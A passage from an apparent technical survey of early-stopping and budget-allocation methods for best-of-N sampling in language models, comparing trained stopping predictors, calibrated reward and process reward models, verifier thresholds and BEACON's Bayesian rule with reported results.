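Stopping based on the ArmoRM score was hardly better than giving every problem the same number of candidates, and Manvi and colleagues conclude that it did not significantly outperform random selection. The trained rule needed an average of 2.2 candidates to reach 89.9%, compared with 6.9 for the ArmoRM rule and 8 when every problem got the same number.

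The reason they give is that a score measures how good an answer is, but not whether this particular model could improve on it. Suppose the threshold is 0.150. On one problem, every answer is correct but ArmoRM scores them all between 0.12 and 0.14, so the system draws all 16 when one would have been enough. On another, wrong answers score about 0.16 and correct ones about 0.19, so the system stops at the first answer even if it is wrong. The threshold is too high for the first problem and too low for the second, even though ArmoRM ranks the second problem's answers perfectly.

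Accuracy was 92.6% when ArmoRM picked the best of 16 answers, compared with 91.0% when the fine-tuned Llama did. In the stopping experiment, however, the fine-tuned Llama picked the final answer in every run, including those where ArmoRM decided when to stop. Using the same selector throughout isolates the effect of the stopping rule, but it also limits the ArmoRM version to 91.0%. An operator already running ArmoRM would let it choose the answer too, and might recover some of the difference.

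Fine-tuning on this data also does not automatically produce a good judge. A conventional reward model with the same base model and training pairs reached only 87.7% when picking the best of 16. Llama without fine-tuning reached 86.7% when asked the same yes-or-no question. Manvi and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to predicting a word, as the model already does, while the conventional design adds a new output layer and trains it from scratch.

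### Would rescaling the scores have closed the gap?

If raw scores fail because their scale shifts between prompts, the obvious remedy is to rescale them within each prompt. Manvi and colleagues did not try this, so their experiment shows only that fine-tuning beats a raw threshold, which is a weak baseline. This omission matters more in light of later work by Kalayci and colleagues, who score each answer by how close its reward comes to an estimated 99th percentile for that prompt. On chat prompts, their rule matched the reward of fixed best-of-N with 15–35% fewer candidates and no trained stopping model.

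Converting rewards to percentiles would probably have closed only part of the gap on GSM8K, even with perfect knowledge of each problem's reward distribution. A percentile threshold of 0.75 accepts one answer in four, so it takes four draws on average for easy and hard prompts alike. Even on a problem that the model always solves, the system would reject correct answers until it drew one with a reward in the top quarter. Such a rule can stop early after a lucky draw, but it cannot move computation from easy problems to hard ones.

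According to Jacobson and colleagues' formula, the best possible percentile rule matches the mean percentile of best-of-8 with 43.75% fewer candidates. The win-or-tie rule matched the accuracy of best-of-8 on GSM8K with 72.5% fewer. The two reductions are not strictly comparable because accuracy and mean percentile are different measures. But when a model gets 84% of problems right at the first attempt, any rule that can detect when a second attempt is pointless can greatly reduce the number of candidates.

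Adding the tie margin would remove this weakness. The rescaled score would then be the share of fresh answers that score no more than 0.01 above the current one, which is what Llama was trained to predict. A direct test would need only a large pool of ArmoRM scores for each GSM8K problem, and would show how well the win-or-tie rule works when the probabilities are exact. However, the margin is in raw reward units, so if ArmoRM compresses its scores on some kinds of prompt, there will be more ties on those prompts and the model will learn to stop too soon.

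Rescaling cannot judge a single answer, because it needs other rewards from the same prompt, and a rule that averages 1.2 or 2.2 candidates rarely has them. In simulations by Jacobson and colleagues, having to estimate the percentiles cut the saving from 25.0% to 10.1%. The simulations covered 24 combinations of model, reward model and dataset, including Llama 3.1 8B with ArmoRM. Even these estimates involved some training, since they relied on a regression fitted to rewards from other prompts. Fine-tuning a model on thousands of prompts takes this further, because the model learns what the text of an answer indicates about the rest of the distribution.

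### Confidence without a reward model

Another approach asks the model whether its answer is correct and stops sampling when the model's confidence is high enough. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from Huang and Damani's, trained three models for this without a reward model or known answers. Before this training, they drew several responses to each training question and asked the model "Is the answer correct?" about each one. The probability of "Yes" was their first confidence value, which was usually too high.

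They then corrected these values using agreement between the responses. The training target for a response is the total confidence of all responses with the same final answer, divided by the total confidence of all responses. Suppose three responses give the answer 9, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth gives 8 with a confidence of 0.6. The target is 2.4/3.0, or 0.8, for each of the first three and 0.2 for the fourth. After training, the model can estimate this value from a single response instead of many samples. The stopping rule accepts the first response whose confidence reaches a threshold.

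Confidence and the win-or-tie probability differ most on prompts the model cannot solve. Confidence should be low for every attempt, so a system that relies on it keeps sampling. The win-or-tie probability should be high, because another attempt would be no better, and a system that uses it stops.

The training improved calibration for all three models on all six datasets. Huang and colleagues measured this by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the error fell from 13.7 to 3.8 percentage points. However, in 5 of the 18 model-dataset pairs, the confidence values became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one fell from 64% to 56%, close to guessing. Good calibration does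 not help a stopping rule if right and wrong answers get similar confidence values.

The evidence that this confidence improves stopping is weaker than the headline result suggests. With an average of 16 responses per question, early stopping raised Llama's accuracy on MathQA, another maths benchmark, from 81.0% under best-of-N to 83.6%. But in a separate comparison in the same paper, best-of-16 reached 84.0% on MathQA when it used the model's own confidence scores to choose a response, which would put early stopping slightly behind. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, early stopping had exactly the same accuracy as a confidence-weighted vote. A rule that returns the first confident response should rarely match a vote so closely, so the reported figures may include some voting that the description of the rule leaves out.

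These comparisons hold the number of responses constant, so they do not measure how many responses early stopping saves. The paper's largest saving, 94.2% fewer samples to reach 85.0% on MathQA, came from the weighted vote. With a small budget, best-of-N beat early stopping, because the low threshold made early stopping accept mediocre answers too soon.

The work shows that choosing between finished answers by the model's own confidence is about as accurate as using a separate reward model of the same size. With best-of-16, each method was more accurate in three of the six comparisons. Huang and colleagues add that confidence naturally ranges from 0 to 1, so one threshold can apply everywhere.

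*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) uses both confidence and agreement to decide when to stop. The model outputs a confidence score from 1 to 10 for each of its responses, and after every batch the system adds up the scores for each distinct answer. It stops when the leading answer is sufficiently likely to stay ahead of the runner-up. The method needs short final answers that the system can compare, so it would suit maths better than open-ended chat.

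### Predicting how much better the next answer would be

The win-or-tie probability also doesn't measure how much better another answer could be. Suppose the current answer has a reward of 0.5 and one new answer in ten would be better. On one prompt the better answers score 0.55, and on another they score 1. The win-or-tie probability is 0.9 in both cases, but the marginal reward of another candidate is 0.005 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. If another candidate is worth generating only when its marginal reward exceeds 0.02, the system should stop on the first prompt and continue on the second.

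*Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as the 2024 work, addresses this. It argues that a single number cannot give the benefit of more samples, because that benefit depends on the whole distribution of rewards. Its method, ZIP-RC, trains a model to predict the joint distribution of an answer's final reward and remaining length, and reads the prediction at every token from unused entries in the model's vocabulary. The system uses these distributions to calculate the expected best reward of a set of attempts, subtracts penalties for computation and delay, and chooses which attempts to start, continue or abandon. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also abandons attempts partway through if they look unpromising.

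ZIP-RC was trained on about 100,000 answers to maths problems, two per problem for each model. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it solved 65.8% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, compared with 53.1% for majority voting with almost the same amount of computation. On a mixture of four benchmarks made up mostly of easier problems, ZIP-RC solved 92.2% and majority voting solved 91.0%.

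The 2025 experiments also included trained self-evaluation, which scored 59.4% on AIME and 91.6% on the mixture. It only weighted the votes among a fixed three samples and did not decide when to stop. Jacobson and colleagues included a baseline meant to resemble the 2024 rule, but it used simulated percentiles instead of a fine-tuned model's predictions. Neither experiment repeats the GSM8K stopping test.

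ZIP-RC's predictions were also fairly rough before generation began. For Qwen3, the predicted distribution of reward and length differed from the one measured over 256 attempts by 0.46, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. Once an answer was complete, the model predicted whether it was correct with 88% accuracy.

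## Training a scorer to recognise an acceptable answer

In Manvi and colleagues' experiments, stopping at a fixed ArmoRM score worked badly, while a generator trained to judge its own answers worked well. Another option is to train the scorer so that a score means the same thing on every prompt, such as the probability that an answer is acceptable or correct. The system could then stop as soon as a candidate's score reached a fixed threshold.

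### What pairwise comparisons leave out

The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model for pairwise comparisons, assumes that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 1 and −1 give the first answer an 88% chance of winning, and so do scores of −2 and −4. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore fits the training data equally well. The reward model learns which answer is better, but the data don't show whether either is good enough, so best-of-N sampling may return the least bad of 32 unacceptable answers.

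A stopping rule requires an estimate of how likely an answer with a given score is to be acceptable. For tasks with a verifier, *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) defines this likelihood as the probability that a candidate with reward r passes verification. It defines this probability separately for each prompt because raw rewards are not comparable between prompts.

### Adding an outside option

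Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the training data by letting labellers reject both answers. They call this choice the outside option, a term from economic models of consumer choice, and fix its score at 0. The probability that a labeller chooses answer i is then

exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R_j)),

where R_i is the answer's score, the sum covers all the answers on offer, and the 1 stands for the outside option. With scores of 1 and −1, labellers reject both answers 24% of the time. With scores of −2 and −4, they reject both 87% of the time. The ranking within each pair is the same as before, but the rejections now fix the zero point.

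A positive score means that labellers would accept the answer more often than not if it were the only one available. Labellers may apply a stricter standard to a factual answer than to a story, and the score measures quality against the standard for each prompt. A threshold of zero can therefore be used for every prompt, although it accepts answers that only half of labellers would approve. For 90% approval, the threshold would have to be ln 9, or about 2.2.

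Collecting such data is feasible. Annotators of an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, could mark both responses as invalid, but its developers discarded those examples before training. Rho and Lee also warn against rebalancing the data when rejections are very common or very rare. If labellers reject both answers in 80% of comparisons, resampling the data to lower that share to 50% raises every learned score by ln 4, or about 1.4. An answer with a true score of −1, which labellers would reject 73% of the time, would then be accepted.

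### Small batches with a calibrated exit

The sampling method divides a budget of N candidates into equal batches. After each batch, the system stops if the best score so far is above a threshold. If no candidate passes by the end, it can return the best one or decline to answer.

Rho and Lee propose a fast setting that keeps the threshold at zero and a cautious setting that raises it as the number of candidates grows. The cautious setting raises the threshold because each extra draw is another chance for the reward model to overrate a bad answer.

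To set the cautious thresholds, they generated 150 answers to each of 500 prompts and picked out the hard prompts, where the reward model accepted almost nothing. Under their statistical test, a prompt qualifies only if at most one of its 150 answers scores above zero. They then pooled the scores from these prompts. If F(r) is the share of pooled scores at or below r, the threshold after n candidates, τ_n, satisfies

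F(τ_n)^n = F(0).

The left side is the probability that all n candidates for a hard prompt score at or below τ_n, and the right side is the probability that a single candidate scores at or below zero. The best of n candidates is therefore no more likely to pass τ_n than a single candidate is to pass a threshold of zero. If one answer in 200 scores above zero, the best of 32 would pass a zero threshold 15% of the time and the calibrated threshold 0.5% of the time. Checking after 16 candidates and again after 32 raises the total chance of passing to about 0.75%. In the experiment, the thresholds were 0.599 after 16 candidates and 0.748 after 32.

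This calibration relies on the reward model to identify the hard prompts. If the model regularly accepts bad answers to a prompt, the prompt looks easy and its scores never enter the pool.

### The test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested both settings on reviews from IMDB, the film website. The generator was a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, fine-tuned to continue a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier stood in for human judgement, so a continuation was acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely positive than not. To create the training data, they generated two continuations for each of 12,000 negative reviews, added random noise to the classifier's scores and to the outside option's score of zero, and recorded the option with the highest total as the labeller's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

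| Method | Unacceptable answers accepted | Acceptable answers rejected | Share of acceptable answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold zero | 210 | 74 | 95.4% |
| Two batches of 16, cautious | 63 | 548 | 65.7% |
| Two batches of 16, fast | 225 | 73 | 95.4% |

The cautious setting cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, which is the 70% fall in "reliability failures" that the paper reports. It also rejected 474 more acceptable answers. That may be a good trade for a customer-service system that can pass difficult queries to a person, but a poor one for a system that has to answer. (The counts for each method add up to 2,000, although the paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts.)

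The two headline results come from different settings. The speed gain comes from the fast setting, which cut mean time per prompt from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, or by just over 22%, with slightly more false acceptances than standard best-of-N.

The experiment also does not test the central claim about training data. Every method used the same outside-option reward model, so the results don't show how a pairwise model with a tuned threshold would have performed. The baseline accepted any score above zero, and raising its threshold might have removed many of the false acceptances without using batches. The standard of acceptability was also the same for every prompt, whereas the main attraction of the outside option is that it can learn standards that vary by prompt.

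### From a success probability to a number of samples

For problems with a correct answer, a scorer can estimate the probability of success directly. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) use a process reward model, which scores solutions step by step, including unfinished ones. They interpret its score as the probability that the generator will reach the correct answer from that point.

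If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a target probability C of at least one success requires

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 0.95 and p = 0.3, the formula gives 8.4, so the system needs nine attempts. An overconfident scorer that reports 0.6 gives 3.3, so the system stops at four, and the real chance that any of them is correct is only 76%. An underconfident scorer that reports 0.15 leads to 19 attempts. This wastes ten attempts but still reaches the target.

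The formula also gives large budgets to nearly hopeless problems, such as 299 attempts when p = 0.01. Damani and colleagues' allocator gives such problems no attempts when the budget is tight. Park and colleagues instead cap the number of attempts, and acknowledge that answering "I don't know" or calling a stronger model might be better.

For best-of-N sampling, the team scores the problem before the generator has written anything, so the method is a form of budget allocation. In MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems*, Greenewald says the adaptation happens while the model solves the problem, which is true of the team's version of beam search, where the scorer adjusts the number of partial solutions at each step.

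### Correcting overconfident scores

To calibrate the scorer, Park and colleagues generated eight solutions to each of 500 training problems from MATH. They then generated eight continuations from each step of each solution and recorded how many reached the correct answer. Finally, they fine-tuned the process reward model to predict these success rates for the generator in use.

Choosing N from the average success probability can give harder problems too few attempts, even when the average is accurate. If half the problems in a group have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.5, the average of 0.3 again leads to nine attempts. The chance of at least one correct answer is then 61% on the harder problems and 99.8% on the easier ones, or about 80% overall instead of 95%. Park and colleagues therefore train the scorer to predict quantiles of the success probability, and set N from the 10% quantile. The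 training loss for this quantile penalises an overestimate nine times as much as an equally large underestimate, which lowers the prediction to a value that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time.

The tests covered six generators, with a target of 99% and a maximum of 64 samples. The original process reward model ranked the finished answers in every case, so calibration affected only the number of answers generated. The AIME test used 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

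| Benchmark and generator | One attempt | Best of 64 | Uncalibrated scorer (mean samples) | Calibrated scorer (mean samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.0) | 46.2% (40.8) |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1.0) | 62.2% (23.2) |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.0) | 83.7% (15.0) |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% (1.2) | 18.0% (61.7) |

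The uncalibrated scorer almost always stopped after one sample, which removed the benefit of best-of-N. With a 99% target, one sample is enough only if the predicted success probability is at least 99%. The mean of 1.2 samples on AIME implies that the scorer predicted this for at least three quarters of the problems, although the generators solved between 0.4% and 14% of the problems at the first attempt. One possible reason is that a process reward model responds to mistakes in the reasoning so far, and there are no mistakes to detect before the solution begins.

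After calibration, the six generators used 23–64% of the full budget on MATH500 and lost between 0.7 and 2.2 points of accuracy. On AIME they used 91–100%, so stopping early saved little. The AIME accuracies are very noisy. The best-of-64 figures appear to come from one run over 60 problems, and the calibrated scorer scored 9 points below best-of-64 with one generator and 7 points above it with another, despite using nearly the same number of samples.

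Calibration mattered less with Math-Shepherd, a different process reward model. Without calibration, sampling stopped after an average of 5.5 samples on MATH500, and Qwen2.5 7B reached 84.4% accuracy. With calibration, the average rose to 6.7 samples but accuracy fell to 83.5%. Best-of-64 reached only 84.6%, so a much smaller fixed N might have achieved most of the saving for this generator too. For the weakest generator, Llama 3.2 1B, calibration raised accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3% but increased the number of samples from 5.5 to 41.

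### A correct answer still has to win

The formula for N assumes that the scorer always picks out a correct answer if there is one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate for a verifier that makes mistakes. Let a be the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. If the system chooses at random among the accepted candidates, it succeeds with probability

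(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N).

The same formula applies if the system stops at the first accepted candidate. As N grows, the success rate approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose the verifier in the earlier problem, where p = 0.3, accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.27 and s is 0.34, so the success rate cannot exceed 79%. Nine attempts give 78%, while the simpler formula predicts 95%. Calibrating p would not help, because the remaining failures come from accepting wrong answers.

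### Thresholds on a trained verifier

A verifier can also score each finished answer and stop the sampling directly. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), the generator labels a claim as supported, refuted or conflicting, with an explanation that the verifier scores. Sampling stops when the best score for one label is far enough above the best score for any other, or after five explanations if they all have the same label. With a limit of 15 explanations, this cut latency by 42.0% and estimated cost by 43.7%, with performance comparable to scoring all 15.

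In October 2026, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* compared a trained verifier's threshold with two simpler stopping rules. The verifier is a fine-tuned copy of the generator, Qwen3-0.6B, that predicts the reasoning from a problem and a proposed answer. Training makes it assign higher probability to reasoning that ends in a correct answer than to reasoning that ends in a wrong one. It scores each new candidate by the average log-probability of the candidate's reasoning, and the system returns the first candidate that scores above a threshold.

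One rule is the vote-lead rule described earlier. The other, a length rule, accepts the first answer whose reasoning is short enough, since long reasoning often means that the problem is hard for the generator. The experiment varied each rule's setting and compared accuracy at equal average numbers of candidates. The tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target.

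| Mean candidates | Countdown: verifier | Countdown: vote | Countdown: length | GSM8K: verifier | GSM8K: vote | GSM8K: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 76.7% | 60.6% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| About 4 | 96.2% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 75.2% | 74.6% | 69.8% |
| About 8 | 96.8% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| About 32 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 86.9% | 76.5% | 75.4% | 69.9% |

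On Countdown, the verifier did much better than voting at every budget, and four candidates were almost as good as 32. But a short program can check a Countdown answer perfectly by evaluating the expression, so the task doesn't need a trained verifier. GSM8K is a more useful test, and there the verifier significantly beat majority vote only at small budgets. It led by 5.3 points at two candidates and by only 0.6 at four and eight.

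Voting does badly with two candidates because it needs several answers to establish a lead, whereas a verifier can accept the first one. With 32 candidates on GSM8K, when most of the answers to a question were wrong, the verifier chose correctly 38.3% of the time, against 19.3% for voting. When most were right, it chose correctly 92.7% of the time, against 99.7% for voting. Questions with mostly right answers were more than twice as common, so the verifier's advantage on one group and its disadvantage on the other nearly cancelled out.

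These accuracies cover only problems where the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. This makes differences between the rules easier to see, but it leaves out problems the generator always solves, where early stopping is safest, and problems it never solves, where a working verifier would use the whole budget. The table therefore does not show how many candidates an ordinary mix of problems would need. The experiment also matched budgets by trying many thresholds, whereas an operator would have to choose one in advance.

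## Stopping without a trained stopping model

Trained verifiers, fine-tuned generators and prompt-based predictors all need scored or labelled answers before they can help decide when to stop. A stopping rule can instead use only the rewards that best-of-N sampling already produces for every candidate. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose such a rule in *BEACON* and argue that it is preferable to a trained one.

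### The objection to trained stopping

Wan and colleagues object that adaptive best-of-N methods require heavy training of auxiliary stopping models. They say this makes the methods hard to adapt to new domains and may introduce bias and reduce output diversity. They offer no experiment to support these claims, and their baselines are training-free methods and fixed best-of-N.

BEACON also cites three works as examples of learning when to stop from reward feedback, but they are a poor match for that description. The first is Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 paper on verifiers, which trained a scorer but no stopping rule, since it drew a fixed 100 candidates per problem. BEACON's results table cites the same paper as the source of ordinary best-of-N sampling.

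Another of the three is *Generative Verifiers* by Zhang and colleagues (2024), whose subtitle describes a way of building reward models. Wan and colleagues group it elsewhere in their paper with methods that rank finished answers without considering the compute used to generate them. The third is OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022). Its title suggests that it is about reward overoptimisation, not stopping, because Goodhart's law holds that a measure is no longer a good one once it becomes a target. None of the three appears to describe a method that learns when to stop.

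For the auxiliary models, Wan and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues, who trained a predictor that sets the budget in advance and does not use reward feedback during sampling. The win-or-tie model of Manvi and colleagues fits the objection much better, but Wan and colleagues mention it only in their survey of related work, as a fine-tuned verifier.

Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) say in *AdaBoN* that Damani and colleagues' predictor needs retraining whenever the domain, language model, decoding strategy or total budget changes. The claim about the budget is too strong for right-or-wrong tasks, where the predictor estimates a single success probability and a formula uses it to calculate the value of any number of candidates. The other three changes could each require retraining, because the training labels are success rates for one language model, with one set of sampling settings, on one kind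 of prompt.

Wan and colleagues also argue that learned rules are ad hoc because they have no guarantee of optimality. But a learned rule that applies a threshold to a calibrated win-or-tie probability can be optimal on right-or-wrong tasks. BEACON's guarantee is also conditional, since it depends on the shape of the reward distribution.

### How BEACON decides

BEACON assumes that the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and variance. The system can draw at most n candidates, usually 32. The aim is again to maximise the expected best reward minus a penalty of c for each candidate drawn.

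The system starts by drawing and scoring three candidates. It then uses Bayesian updating, which combines a prior belief about the mean and variance with the observed rewards. BEACON's default prior carries no information about the prompt, so the estimates depend only on the rewards. After k rewards with mean μ and sample standard deviation s, the predicted distribution for the next reward is centred on μ and has an estimated spread of

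σ = s√(1 + 1/k).

The predicted distribution is a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution because the mean and variance are still uncertain. With only two rewards, the tails would be so heavy that the expected gain from another draw would be infinite. BEACON therefore needs three candidates before it can decide whether to stop.

Next, the system measures how far the best reward, z, lies above the mean in units of the spread:

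ẑ = (z − μ)/σ.

It looks up ẑ in a precomputed table to find an index, h. The index is the cost per candidate, again in units of the spread, at which stopping and continuing are equally good. The system stops if

h ≤ c/σ

and otherwise draws another candidate, updates μ, σ and z, and checks again. When it stops, it returns the candidate with the highest reward.

The table is necessary because looking one candidate ahead is no longer enough. When the distribution is known, the next reward matters only if it raises the best score, but when the distribution is unknown, the reward also changes the estimates. A surprisingly high reward may show that the distribution is wide enough to justify further sampling, and the index includes the value of that sampling. Baucells and Zorc, who also co-wrote BEACON, had already shown that the optimal rule for normal rewards takes this form. The index depends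 only on the number of candidates drawn, the maximum number allowed and ẑ, so an operator can calculate the table once and use it for every prompt.

The threshold also changes during sampling, unlike the threshold for a known distribution. Ten poor candidates in a row lower the estimated mean, which makes the current best look more exceptional and stopping more likely.

### Worked decisions

Wan and colleagues give some illustrative rewards that show how the rule works at their recommended cost of 0.1. After three candidates, the expected gain from exactly one more is

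σ(√(2 + ẑ²) − ẑ)/2.

Dividing this by σ gives a minimum value for the index, since it leaves out the value of any later draws.

For the prompt "What is 2 + 2?", the first three rewards are 0.95, 0.98 and 0.96. Their mean is 0.963 and the estimated spread is 0.018, so c/σ is 5.7. The best reward is 0.94 spreads above the mean, and one more draw would raise it by 0.38 spreads on average. Later draws raise the index somewhat, but it stays below 1, so the system stops. In reward units, c is 0.1, and another candidate would add about 0.007 to the best reward.

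For a question about how the US states got their names, the first three candidates have rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.5. The estimated spread is 0.48 and the cost of another candidate is 0.1, so c/σ is about 0.21. The best reward is 0.69 spreads above the mean, and one more draw would improve on it by an average of 0.44 spreads, or about 0.21 in reward. The index is therefore at least 0.44, which is above c/σ, so the system continues. If the fourth reward is 0.8, the spread rises to 0.60, and a fifth candidate would still add about 0.13 on average.

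BEACON can also stop early when every answer is bad. In another illustration, three failed proofs of Fermat's last theorem have rewards of −2.0, −2.2 and −1.8, and BEACON stops sampling. The decision is close, since the expected gain from one more candidate is about 0.09.

One unusually bad answer can have the opposite effect and prolong sampling. If the third answer to "What is 2 + 2?" had a reward of −2.0 instead of 0.96, the estimated spread would be almost 2, and the expected gain from another candidate would rise from 0.007 to 0.98. The system would keep sampling even though it already had two nearly perfect answers. To limit this, BEACON replaces any reward below the predicted 1st percentile with the current mean before updating its estimates. The filter applies only from the fourth candidate, so it would not help in this example.

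### Is the normal assumption reasonable?

The chance of improvement hardly depends on the assumption that rewards are normally distributed. If candidates are independent and ties are negligible, a fourth candidate has a one-in-four chance of beating the best of the first three, whatever the reward distribution. But the stopping decision also depends on how much better the new answer would be. Three rewards contain little information about this, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

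Wan and colleagues plotted rewards from Nemotron, the reward model in most of their examples, and found that the rewards for correct and incorrect answers were each roughly normally distributed. But a single prompt can produce both kinds of answer, and the combined distribution may have two peaks. In their example of simplifying √242, two wrong answers have rewards of −1.5 and −1.2, while two correct ones have 0.95 and 0.93. A correct answer's reward may then be close to the best possible, but a normal distribution fitted to all four rewards would predict substantial room for improvement.

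Raman and colleagues examined reward distributions for 12 combinations of language model and reward model. Most were smooth with a few peaks, and some were skewed. Smoothness helps any method that estimates the distribution from a sample, but multiple peaks and skewness violate BEACON's assumption.

BEACON has a separate version for right-or-wrong rewards, which estimates the success probability instead. If the prior treats every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the predicted chance of success on the next draw after f wrong answers and no correct ones is 1/(f + 2). With a cost of 0.02 per draw and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the system stops after 48 wrong answers, when this chance falls to 0.02. With a maximum of 32 draws, it would use all 32 on every prompt the model can't solve. A different prior could make it stop sooner, but choosing such a prior requires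 some reason to expect failure.

### Results against best-of-32

Wan and colleagues tested BEACON on 120 maths problems from three sources and on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an automated judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The table shows their results with the Nemotron reward model, as accuracy for maths and win rate for AlpacaEval.

| Generator and task | One answer | Best of 32 | BEACON | BEACON's mean candidates |
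|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, maths | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-mini, maths | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval | 16.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval | 22.5% | 36.0% | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Grok-3-mini, AlpacaEval | 82.0% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 4.0 |

With Qwen, BEACON used about 80% fewer candidates than best-of-32 on maths and kept 90% of the improvement over a single answer. On AlpacaEval, it used 76% fewer and kept 81% of the improvement.

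The losses are small, between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points. The 1.2-point loss for Qwen on maths corresponds to one or two problems, so it could easily be chance. For Llama, five repeated runs gave accuracies of 32.8% and 33.4%, a gap smaller than either standard error (1.6 and 1.3 points). But BEACON scored lower in all six comparisons in the table, and in five of the six with a second reward model, so stopping early probably does reduce accuracy slightly.

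A reduction of 80% is also more than the best possible stopping rule can achieve at equal mean percentile. Jacobson and colleagues show that a rule averaging N candidates can reach a mean reward percentile of at most 1 − 1/(2N). With 6.5 candidates this limit is 0.923, which equals the mean for best-of-12, whereas best-of-32 reaches 0.970. BEACON must therefore have returned lower-ranked answers on average than best-of-32, but the difference in rank reduced accuracy only slightly.

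BEACON can generate fewer candidates than a percentile rule because it accounts for how much rewards vary on each prompt. If all the answers to a prompt have similar rewards, stopping with a lower-ranked one loses little reward, and the system can use its candidates on prompts where rewards vary more. This makes sense only if a reward difference of 0.1 means roughly the same thing on every prompt. The same assumption weakens Damani and colleagues' allocator for chat.

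Comparing BEACON with a fixed N equal to its own average is fairer than comparing it with best-of-32, since a fixed N of 8 or 12 might also lose little accuracy. Wan and colleagues made this comparison by adjusting the cost parameter. They report higher accuracy and reward for BEACON at the same average number of candidates, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from being compared with an unnecessarily large N.

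### An optimistic estimate of the threshold

Kalayci and colleagues base their stopping rule on the optimal threshold τ in the Pandora's box problem. Because they don't know τ, they calculate an upper confidence bound after each draw, a value that τ is unlikely to exceed given the rewards so far. The system stops when its best reward reaches this bound.

Using an upper bound makes the system err towards drawing too many candidates. The extra draws use compute, but they also improve the estimate, so the system can correct the error. If it stops too early because the estimated threshold was too low, it collects no more rewards and so cannot correct the estimate.

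The proof compares the adaptive rule with the optimal one, which uses the true reward distribution. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the rules differ only when the best reward so far lies between τ and the upper bound, where the optimal rule stops and the adaptive rule continues. Near τ, the expected gain from another candidate is almost equal to its cost, so each extra draw loses little. If the bound is at most w above τ, the expected loss per extra draw is at most w times the probability that a fresh reward exceeds τ. Summing these losses over all possible extra draws gives the guarantee.

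They work this out in full for exponentially distributed rewards. If the mean reward is m, the optimal threshold is

τ = m ln(m/c).

The loss is guaranteed to be at most about m, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With m = 1 and c = 0.02, the threshold and the expected net value of the optimal rule are both 3.9. If c falls to 0.0002, both rise to 8.5, but the bound on the loss does not grow. The guarantee is therefore more useful when c is small and the optimal search is long.

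The proof doesn't account for a cap in the formula for the mean's confidence interval, which limits the interval to 50% above and below the sample mean. For 95% confidence, the cap applies until the system has drawn about 370 candidates. After one draw, the interval contains the true mean only 38% of the time. As written, the result doesn't establish the promised confidence for searches of the length that best-of-N systems normally use.

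### Rescaling rewards by acceptance

Kalayci and colleagues' practical algorithm has to handle rewards on different scales. It takes the estimated 99th percentile of the prompt's rewards as a benchmark, κ, and converts a reward v into an acceptance rate:

min{2e^v/(e^v + e^κ), 1}.

The fraction e^v/(e^v + e^κ) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers an answer with reward v to one with the benchmark reward κ. This probability is one half when v equals κ, so doubling it gives an acceptance rate of 1. The acceptance rate is 0.54 for a reward one unit below the benchmark and 0.24 for a reward two units below. Rewards above κ don't increase the acceptance rate, so further search has no benefit once an answer reaches the benchmark.

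To estimate κ, the system first collects a minimum number of candidates. It takes the exponential of each reward and fits an exponential distribution to the values above the median, since only good answers affect the threshold. It then makes high and low estimates of how far this upper tail extends. It uses the low estimate to set the benchmark and the high estimate to calculate how much might be gained from another candidate. The operator can set a cost per candidate, or choose a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9, and have sampling stop when the best candidate reaches it.

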